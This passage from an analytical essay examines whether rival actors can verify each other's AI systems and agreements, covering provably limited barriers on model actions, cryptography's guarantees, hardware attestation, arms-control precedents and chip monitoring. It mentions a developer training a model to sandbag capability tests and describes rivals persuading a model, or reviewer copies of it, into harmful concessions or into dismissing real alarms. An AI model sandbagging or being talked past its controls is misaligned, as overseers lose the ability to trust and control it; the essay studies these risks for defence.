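A more practical suggestion is to leave the model unproved and verify a small program that controls its actions. The program carries out a request from the model only if the program's rules allow it. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked provable mechanisms of this sort ninth in importance, and gave the unauthorised copying of data out of a system as an example of what such mechanisms should prevent.

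Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the barrier lets only one gigabyte a day leave the building. Sending the weights out would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, no matter what an attacker had tricked the model into doing. The proof doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so adversarial inputs and backdoors can't invalidate it, but it has to cover every way data could leave the building.

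A rival that persuades the model instead of breaking in is much harder to stop, because it can get the model to misuse actions the barrier allows. A model that negotiates must be able to make concessions, and a rival might talk it into a ruinous one. A model that watches for attacks must be able to dismiss false alarms, and a rival might persuade it to dismiss a real one. The owner can tighten the rules, but a barrier that blocked every harmful concession would also block most useful ones.

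Language models are already good at persuasion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had 900 people debate either another person or the model. Even GPT-4, now an old model, was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties, when it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics. But these were short debates on ordinary policy questions, and changing a stranger's opinion slightly is much easier than getting a guarded institution to disarm.

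A rival can also target the people or AI systems that can change the barrier's rules. Suppose the rival has a 0.5 chance of persuading the model to request a dangerous change. Two independent reviewers must then approve it, and the rival has a 0.3 chance of persuading each one. The attack's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045, which is far below the ordinary stability threshold of 0.6 but above the 0.01 threshold for a very large prize. If both reviewers are copies of the model, however, an argument that persuades the model will probably persuade them too, and the chance rises towards 0.5. An autonomous AI system made up entirely of copies of one model would be especially vulnerable.

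Persuasion also weakens rivals' other protections. A victim that has lost its data centres knows to restore them or retaliate, but one that has been talked into a bad decision may keep defending it.

Rivals can reduce the danger by limiting what they send each other. If a daily inspection report consists of ten yes-or-no answers, there are only 1,024 possible reports, and the owner can test its model on every one. This is as good as a proof if the model keeps no memory of earlier reports and always responds to the same report in the same way. A model with memory would have to be tested on sequences of reports, and three reports in a row allow about a billion combinations. Routine checks could work this way, but negotiating a new agreement or settling a dispute could not, because the rivals would have to give each other reasons.

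## What cryptography guarantees

Rivals that exchange inspection reports need to know that the reports have not been forged, and each rival needs its machines to obey only its own orders. Both depend on cryptography. Proofs about software usually assume that the cryptography is secure, so premise 4 also depends on how much anyone can prove about cryptography itself. The proof is complete for one old cipher, the one-time pad. For most newer schemes, mathematicians can at best prove that an attack would also solve a problem nobody has yet solved. For some widely used ciphers, the only evidence of security is that attacks have failed for many years.

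### A cipher that no computer can break

A one-time pad is a secret list of random bits that two parties share and use only once. The sender combines each bit of the message with the next bit of the pad, writing 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. If the message is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the encrypted message is 1101. The recipient combines 1101 with the same pad and gets 1011 back.

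An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try all 16 possible pads, but this would produce all 16 possible messages, once each. The pad 1101 gives 0000, for example, and the pad 0010 gives 1111. Every pad was equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that this is true for messages of any length, and that any cipher this strong needs a key at least as long as the message.

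The proof assumes that nobody uses the pad twice. If the sender encrypts a second message, 0011, with the same pad, the result is 0101. An eavesdropper can see that 1101 and 0101 differ only in the first bit, so the original messages must also differ only there. The Soviet Union printed some of its pad pages twice in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

A one-time pad also doesn't prevent tampering. If the last bit of a message shows whether an offer is accepted, anyone who intercepts the message can flip that bit without being able to read it. Users can add other one-time keys to detect such changes, however powerful the attacker's computers are, and can make the chance of missing a forgery as small as they like.

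Two rivals could meet the requirements of a one-time pad. If their negotiators exchanged 20-terabyte drives of random bits when they signed an agreement, they could send a gigabyte a day for about 55 years. But each would have to trust that the bits were random and that nobody had copied the drives. Pads are also useless between parties that have never met, which is why most of the internet uses weaker encryption.

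### Proof by reduction

In public-key encryption, each party publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it and keeps a private key to decrypt them. The scheme can't be secure against a computer with unlimited power, which could try every private key until one matched. Cryptographers therefore look for a reduction, a method of turning any successful attack into a solution to a problem they believe is hard.

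An encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 has a short security proof. The private key is a pair of prime numbers, and the public key is their product, N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and keeps the remainder. If the primes are 7 and 11, N is 77, and the number 10 is encrypted as 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. Someone who knows the primes can easily work backwards from 23.

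Suppose a machine could do this without the primes. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 23 when divided by 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine can't determine which one the sender started with. If the sender started with 10 and the machine returns 32, the sender subtracts 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. An answer of 45 reveals the other prime, 7, while 10 and 67 reveal neither, so each attempt has an even chance of working. A machine that broke the scheme could therefore be used to factor N, which nobody knows how to do when N has hundreds of digits.

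Experience is the only evidence that factoring is hard. AES, the standard cipher for large amounts of data, doesn't even have a reduction to a famous problem. People trust it because experts have attacked it since the late 1990s without much success. A scheme trusted on such evidence can fail suddenly. SIKE, which NIST was considering as a future standard, had survived for about a decade before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, using one core of an ordinary processor for about an hour.

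### What these proofs leave out

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that such proofs often guarantee less than their name suggests. One reason is that an attacker may be able to get the owner's help. In Rabin's scheme, an attacker who persuades the owner to decrypt 23 and reveal the answer can find the primes, because the owner has done the work of the imaginary machine. The argument that proves the scheme secure against an eavesdropper therefore also shows how to break it if the owner decrypts numbers the attacker chooses.

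A reduction may also take far more steps than the attack it starts from. Suppose it takes 2⁴⁰ times as many, and the best way to solve the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2⁸⁸ steps. A billion machines, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps but only about ten years for 2⁸⁸. Koblitz and Menezes complained that designers often choose key sizes as if this loss didn't matter.

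Published proofs can also be wrong. In 2001, Victor Shoup found a gap in the 1994 security proof for a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA, the best-known public-key scheme. Other cryptographers then found a valid proof for the version in use. Checking proofs by computer should prevent most such mistakes, but it can't ensure that the definition of security covers what attackers will do.

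The 2017 attack on WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi at the time, exploited an omission of this kind. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The device then uses the key and a counter to generate a stream of bits, which it combines with its data like a one-time pad. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the four-message exchange kept the key secret.

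Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could block the fourth message. The access point, receiving no reply, would resend its third message. The device would then reinstall the same key, reset its counter, and encrypt new data with bits it had already used. The key stayed secret, as had been proved, but the attacker could compare two messages encrypted with the same bits, just as the Americans had compared the Soviet ones. The proofs hadn't covered when a device should install the key. Manufacturers could fix this with a small software change, which is much easier than replacing the underlying mathematics.

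### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof that the underlying problems are hard would help. The most famous question about this kind of hardness is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. If the two were the same, an attacker could in principle quickly find any key that it could recognise as correct.

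A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself make any cipher secure. It would show that some problems in NP are hard in some cases, whereas a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. The user must also be able to create a hard problem together with its answer. Nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so it might be easy even if P ≠ NP. And P versus NP concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so a proof might not apply to 256-bit keys.

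In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo named some possible worlds for cryptography. In Minicrypt, people who already share a key can encrypt messages, and digital signatures work, but strangers can't agree on a secret over a public line, as they can in Cryptomania. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that public-key encryption relies on shaky assumptions that mathematical work by AI might disprove. Losing it would badly damage online shopping, but two rivals could tolerate the loss if their negotiators can meet and exchange keys.

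In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written, computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns programs that can only add and multiply numbers. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Such programs can compute the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but the proofs show that they can't do the same for the permanent. This was an enormous advance on an earlier AI proof that had excited Aaronson in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. That proof showed only that the work of computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix grows at least slightly faster than n², the number of entries.

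But an attacker's computer can also examine individual bits, compare them and choose its next step based on the results, and the proofs don't cover programs that do this. VP ≠ VNP isn't known to imply even P ≠ NP. Nobody knows how to turn the permanent into a cipher either, because the legitimate recipient would need a shortcut that the attacker lacked.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that, that same week, there were rumours that AI models were close to settling P versus NP. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes an article in The Information saying that OpenAI's chief research officer had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography.

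On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some schemes based on structured lattices. The new post-quantum standards, which NIST approved to withstand quantum computers, also rely on structured lattices. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) writes that only an astronomically large quantum computer could threaten today's systems, and that the work does not improve attacks by ordinary computers.

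In a separate warning two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency cited discoveries by AI companies affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move.

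Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had independently discovered that some of the cryptography the internet relies on is mathematically weaker than people thought, and always has been. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice attack and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They also plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that a British official, whose agency the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

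Nobody has officially said which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026) notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections that have not yet moved to the new standards, but accepted a 384-bit curve and RSA with 3,072-bit keys as stopgaps. Valsorda infers that the 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026) cautions in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm's absence from the list does not by itself suggest that it is weak.

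*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Schneier has since heard from a source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, is broken. To cryptographers, "broken" may only mean that an attack is faster than it should be. If somebody could break P-256 in 2⁹⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, the billion machines would still need about 39 years. It is less clear whether RSA is affected. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which the government or the labs had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was at risk too. The Financial Times, however, reported that the findings do not break the common 2,048-bit version.

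Goldwasser argues for disclosing such discoveries carefully, so that defenders have time to respond, but against slowing the research. She thinks mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few laboratories, and that people come to trust cryptography because it survives attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports her argument. Her advice may not have prevailed, however. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the companies' cryptography research and wanted a first look at future findings. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

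### An advance that a rival cannot detect

The two companies told their government, and the public learned of the weaknesses within months. A rival that found them first could have kept them secret. IBM's cryptographers understood a powerful way of attacking ciphers by 1974 but kept it quiet at the NSA's request, and academic researchers published it only around 1990. The NSA also put a backdoor in a standard random-number generator (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the agency knew about a weakness in 256-bit curves all along, although there is no direct evidence.

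Such an advantage is harder to detect than a software exploit. An attacker using an exploit has to access the victim's machines, which may leave traces, but it can decrypt recorded messages on its own computers. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, and a victim that switches to new encryption can't protect messages a rival has already recorded.

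A mathematical weakness can also defeat several defences at once. Suppose a rival has three barriers, and an attacker has an independent 0.2 chance of getting past each. Its chance of getting past all three is 0.008, just below the stability threshold of 0.01 for a very large prize. But if all three barriers recognise their owner by the same kind of digital signature, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker has secretly learned to forge it, the total rises to

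0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058,

which is well above the threshold.

The rival could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to forge both. If there is an independent 5% chance that the attacker can forge each kind, the total falls back to about 0.01. The chances may not be independent, however, because an AI able to break one scheme may also be able to break the other. Rivals should also be able to replace a scheme quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the episode has made this agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, the measure of readiness.

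Premise 4, read strictly, therefore holds for one-time pads and a few similar schemes but not for most cryptography. A rival can still be confident in a scheme that the world's best mathematicians and AI models have failed to break. But that confidence has the same weakness as confidence based on a search that found no software flaws, because the other side may have a better model.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

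Cryptography can also help rivals exchange information when they don't trust each other. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope and is not a promise, as it would be in game theory. Suppose two rivals agree to declare how many AI chips they own, but neither wants to go first in case the other adjusts its answer. Each adds a long random string to its number and publishes a fingerprint of the result, using a function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The random string prevents a rival from computing the fingerprint of every number up to ten million and seeing which one matches. Once both fingerprints are public, the rivals reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's match the published fingerprint.

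A commitment should hide a number until its owner reveals it and prevent the owner from changing it, but it can't guarantee both against someone with unlimited computing power. If the commitment reveals nothing at all, it must be consistent with every possible number, so an owner with enough computing power could open it to show any of them. Rivals therefore have to choose which protection to leave vulnerable to a secret mathematical advance. A commitment also shows only that the number hasn't changed, so a rival can still commit to a false one.

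Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, can show that a statement is true while keeping the evidence for it hidden. Suppose A wants to convince B that it knows a number whose square leaves 23 when divided by 77, without revealing that the number is 10. A picks a random number, say 5, and sends B the remainder its square leaves, 25. B then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, A must reveal the 5, and B checks that its square leaves 25. If it lands tails, A must reveal 5 × 10, or 50, and B checks that 50² leaves the same remainder as 25 × 23, which is 36.

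If A doesn't know a suitable number, it can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so B has a one-in-two chance of catching it in each round. A's chance of passing 20 rounds is then about one in a million. B learns nothing about the 10, because in each round it sees either a random number or the 10 disguised by a random number. With numbers this small, B could find A's number by trying every possibility, so a real version would use an N of several hundred digits.

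Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that, if one-way functions exist, anything with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. Physicists have adapted the idea to nuclear warhead inspection. A could similarly commit to its program and then prove that the hidden program meets an agreed specification. B would get the assurance of formal verification without seeing A's code.

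This would take far more computing than checking an ordinary proof, which could be a serious obstacle when the ordinary proof has millions of lines. The most compact zero-knowledge proofs also rely on the prover being unable to solve some hard problem, so a rival with a secret mathematical advance might be able to forge a proof of something false. Even a sound proof about the hidden program doesn't show that A's machines are running it.

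### Attestation on a rival's machine

Attestation is meant to fill this gap. It is a cryptographically signed report, usually from hardware, of which software a machine is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a certificate for it. When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's fingerprint. B sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprint so that A can't send an old report. B then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program A promised to run.

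The program often runs in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the companies' staff with their data. A rival could use one to show which code its AI runs, provided the owner really can't interfere.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that cast doubt on this: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory to watch or redirect the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost about $50 for one attack and less than $1,000 for each of the others. Between them, the attacks affected enclaves from Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors. The researchers could read protected data and, in some cases, recover the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone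 with such a key can falsely report that a machine is running the promised program.

The manufacturers replied that their enclaves were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. This is reasonable for cloud computing, where the customer mainly fears hackers and a dishonest employee would have to tamper with a server unnoticed. Between rivals, however, the party with the strongest motive to cheat owns the machine, and its best engineers can work on it in private for as long as it likes.

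Attestation also depends on the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based in one rival's country, or that rival's government can pressure it, the other rival has little reason to trust its certificates. Attestation depends on secure signatures too. Intel's enclaves sign their reports using P-256, so if the rumoured weakness in that curve is real, a rival who can exploit it could forge a report without touching the hardware.

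Future chips could use post-quantum signatures and stronger memory encryption, which would make forgery harder. Rivals could also put the machines in sealed cases that reveal tampering, keep them under cameras that both sides control, or leave them in a third country. The cryptography would then need to resist only what an owner could do without breaking the seals, but each rival would have to let inspectors in to check the seals.

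## What arms control can verify

The history of nuclear arms control is evidence against premise 5, which says that only proof can make rivals confident enough to leave each other alone. For decades the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept to limits on their most dangerous weapons, although neither could prove that the other was complying and nobody could force either of them to. According to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR 2019), each side collected its own evidence, decided for itself whether the other was complying, and raised complaints in joint committees.

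### Detecting violations in time

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) acknowledges that no treaty is completely verifiable. American officials therefore needed a lower standard. In the 1970s, starting under President Nixon, they considered verification adequate if they were highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and remove the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax, because the Soviet Union could break minor rules at will. The administration asked for "effective" verification, which also had to detect violations that called only for a political response.

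The two standards turned out to be similar. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that a new missile treaty gave high but not perfect confidence. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, cites Nitze, who defined effective verification as detecting a significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit from it.

Both standards depend on whether

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation matters.

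Verification is adequate if it detects cheating early enough for the rival to respond before the military balance changes. For example, if a cheater needs three years to build enough missiles to change the balance, its rival can take a year to notice and 18 months to respond. Allan Krass of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI argued in 1985 that no other standard was workable, because treating every violation as equally important would create political tensions that no treaty could survive.

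### Treaties that held without certainty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced agreements in 1972 (SALT I) and 1979 (SALT II) that each side monitored from outside the other's territory, mainly with satellites and radar. The limits depended partly on what could be monitored this way. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that this is partly why SALT I limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads. The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and in SALT II they agreed to make certain kinds of weapon visibly different from one another.

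The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles carried on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. Each side therefore let the other's inspectors visit its bases and keep a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories. According to Hafemeister, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles. But it had transferred another 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them, and the United States learned of these only in 1990, when East Germany announced it was getting rid of its share. The treaty survived, probably because 72 short-range missiles made little difference to American security.

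Monitoring can also produce false alarms. In 1987 the United States said the Soviet Union had probably tested nuclear weapons above an agreed size. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the subject, recalls that American agencies were split three to three over how to allow for geological differences between the Soviet and Nevada test sites when estimating the size of an explosion. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped to settle the question, and the United States withdrew the accusation in 1990.

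Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, though the host could cover them to hide their design. Woolf reports that the two sides became used to resolving questions together over the treaty's 15 years. In 2002 they signed a new treaty without detailed verification measures. The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, explained that neither side had any interest in evading limits that matched their existing plans. An agreement therefore needs more verification when the parties are more tempted to cheat.

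The worst failure was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected ten years later. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and the precedent is worrying for software because it poses a similar problem.

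The INF Treaty failed in a different way, because the United States detected a violation but found no response that would make Russia comply. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, thinks responding to violations is probably the weakest part of verification. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the agreements.

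The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023. The record shows that agreements do not need certainty, but it also suggests that they seldom outlast the political conditions that produced them.

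### When inspection helps an attacker

States rarely agree to inspections, even though inspections can reveal cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that their findings would help a rival attack it.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. If one ignores a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the agreement when

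(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the owner would gain from the weapon, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most the cheater can lose if the other side finds out. A successful effort also counts as detected, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon will reveal it in order to bargain.

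Suppose G is 40, k is 2 and S is 20. If the effort has a 0.1 chance of success in each period, both sides of the formula equal 2 even when τ is zero, so the agreement needs no monitoring. If the chance is 0.5, τ must be at least 0.8. Battleships were of the slow kind, since they took years to build, usually in the open. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s relied on spies and newspapers for monitoring. But civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because it feared they would see how low its military stocks were.

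The earlier model, in which an attack is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 0.6, can also include the second half of the problem. Suppose the monitoring state's chance of success is 0.2 without inspections and rises by 0.05 for every 0.1 added to τ. At τ = 0.8, the chance is exactly 0.6, so an agreement is just possible. If inspections revealed slightly more and the chance rose by 0.06 for every 0.1 instead, it would reach 0.68, and the other state would be safer keeping the inspectors out.

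Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the programmes and also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting Saddam. That is hard to know, since the United States may have had other reasons to invade. But they support the trade-off itself with recordings in which Saddam's officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime.

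Inspectors can sometimes verify compliance without learning other military secrets. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American factories. They settled for a sensor at one Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones.

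### Why exploits are harder to control than missiles

An exploit may be a file small enough to email, so its owner can delete it in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere. Cutting a missile in half, by contrast, destroys it. Coe and Vaynman mention in passing that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian vessels.

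Secrecy also makes their formula harder to satisfy. A state may want everyone to know about its new missile, but the owner of an exploit wants to keep it secret because the victim could patch the flaw. Success then no longer exposes the effort, and the left-hand side of the formula shrinks to τ × S. With the same numbers, τ must be at least 0.1 in the slow case and 0.9 in the fast one. It is hard to imagine outside monitors having a 90% chance of noticing a few programmers, or a few copies of an AI model, looking for flaws in somebody else's software.

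To verify that a rival held no exploits, inspectors would have to search all its files and question all its staff. They would also have to examine its AI models, because a model that has found a flaw once can probably find it again. Even then they could not be sure they had found everything, and they would have learned almost everything they needed to break into the rival's systems.

If rivals agreed to share the flaws they found, one that had found 100 might disclose 95 and withhold the five most useful. The other could check by running its own search. If 38 of the 40 flaws it found were already on the disclosed list, that would suggest its rival had disclosed about 95% of the flaws such a search can find. But a dishonest rival would withhold the flaws that the other was least likely to find.

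In 2022 researchers showed that someone could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove they had a working exploit for a particular program without revealing how it worked. A rival could therefore prove that its threat was real without giving up the exploit, although the victim would then know which program to search. No similar proof can show that a rival has no exploits, because it could hide any it had.

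In 2018, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attributed the lack of cyber arms control agreements to the difficulty of measuring states' relative strength, monitoring compliance and enforcing the rules. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control for technology with both civilian and military uses is hardest when those uses are difficult to distinguish and the technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more secrets if the technology is widespread. Software has both problems to an unusual degree. Defenders search for flaws to patch in the same way that attackers search for flaws to exploit, so a ban on searching would leave everyone less secure.

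Existing cyber agreements mostly restrict what states do with their abilities. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Security firms reported fewer Chinese break-ins of this kind afterwards, though the decline had started before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement was weak, but it needed no inspectors, since the victims could look for break-ins on their own computers.

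### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that required a country to dismantle 500 nuclear warheads would face the trade-off in a very pure form. Inspectors would need to know that the objects were real warheads, but no country would let a rival study their design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in 2014, based on the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. It uses trays of detectors in which neutrons produce countable bubbles. With simplified numbers, it works like this:

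1. The inspector picks a warhead at random from a deployed missile. It is almost certainly real, so it can serve as the standard of comparison.
2. The host secretly puts some bubbles into each detector in advance. Where a real warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles, the host puts in 700. Where it would let through enough for 600, the host puts in 400.
3. The inspector decides which tray to place behind the known warhead and which behind the one being tested.
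4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto its tray.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. Behind a real warhead every detector shows about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design.

A fake that let through enough neutrons for 450 bubbles at the first spot would produce a count of 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is only about 32, so the extra 150 would stand out. The host could try to hide the fake by starting that detector at 550, but if the inspector put the same tray behind the known warhead, the count would be 850. The host has an even chance of being caught each time, and its chance of getting away with ten such tests is less than one in a thousand. The host must also vary the starting numbers randomly, because otherwise the inspector could work out from the variation in each detector how many neutrons had come through.

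Glaser, Goldston and others tested the idea in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. The method doesn't depend on any unproved mathematics, but both sides must trust the equipment. This is one reason for using bubble detectors, which are harder to tamper with secretly than electronics.

The warhead test has a partial counterpart in software, where fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs let a rival vouch for a program without revealing it. But the warhead test only examines objects that the host presents, so it cannot show that no others are hidden elsewhere. Inspectors would also have to watch factories and storage sites. Exploits have no equivalent sites to watch, except perhaps the data centres where AI models search for flaws.

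### Monitoring chips and data centres

Computing power, like battleships, is much harder to hide than exploits are. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND paper by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually monitor such work in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology.

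*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in detail. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that can read everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could sign a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train" without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the signing keys and could also destroy the chip. The enclosure would also contain the chip's memory, which should prevent attacks like those of 2025 on the link between processor and memory.

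Rivals would still need to trust the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two hostile blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and that the chip should lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them with a chance of

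1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Sampling would have a 99.9% chance of missing a single sabotaged device. It is therefore useless against a thief who needs only one such device to copy a model out of the system, but fairly good at preventing a large secret training run, which needs many chips. A state could also hoard ordinary chips without guarantee processors, so other states would have to track chip production and search for hidden data centres.

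The hardest test is sudden defection, in which a state expels the inspectors and puts all its chips to forbidden use at once. If the devices only report, its rivals will notice quickly when the reports stop, but nothing prevents the state from continuing. Its head start is the time its rivals take to notice and restart their own projects. If they notice in a week and restart in two months, the head start is a little over two months, which may not be enough if a decisive weapon takes two years to build.

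Petrie and colleagues also describe devices that enforce rules, so a defector would have to break into thousands of enclosures before it could misuse the chips inside. The chips could also stop working unless they received an approved update about every three months. *International Security Applications* models both kinds of agreement and finds that they could be stable under reasonable assumptions. That seems plausible as long as turning computing power into a decisive advantage takes much longer than responding. If a small lead could produce domination within weeks, no realistic detection time would be short enough.

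Even a perfect system of this kind would reveal little about exploits. Petrie and colleagues admit that tests of what a model can do are still unreliable, because a developer might train the model to do badly on them. Searching for flaws also takes far less computing power than training a model. Opus 4.6's attempts to exploit Firefox cost only about $4,000, and a system designed to watch thousands of chips would not detect computing on that scale. If inspectors saw a model reading a rival's code, the model's owner could say that it was looking for bugs to report.

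### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents that generally obey their government but refuse to do anything that would break a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk was above an agreed level. For example, an agent bound by a treaty against attacking power grids would decline an order to prepare such an attack. A special tribunal could settle disputes over what the treaty means, and the agents would follow its rulings.

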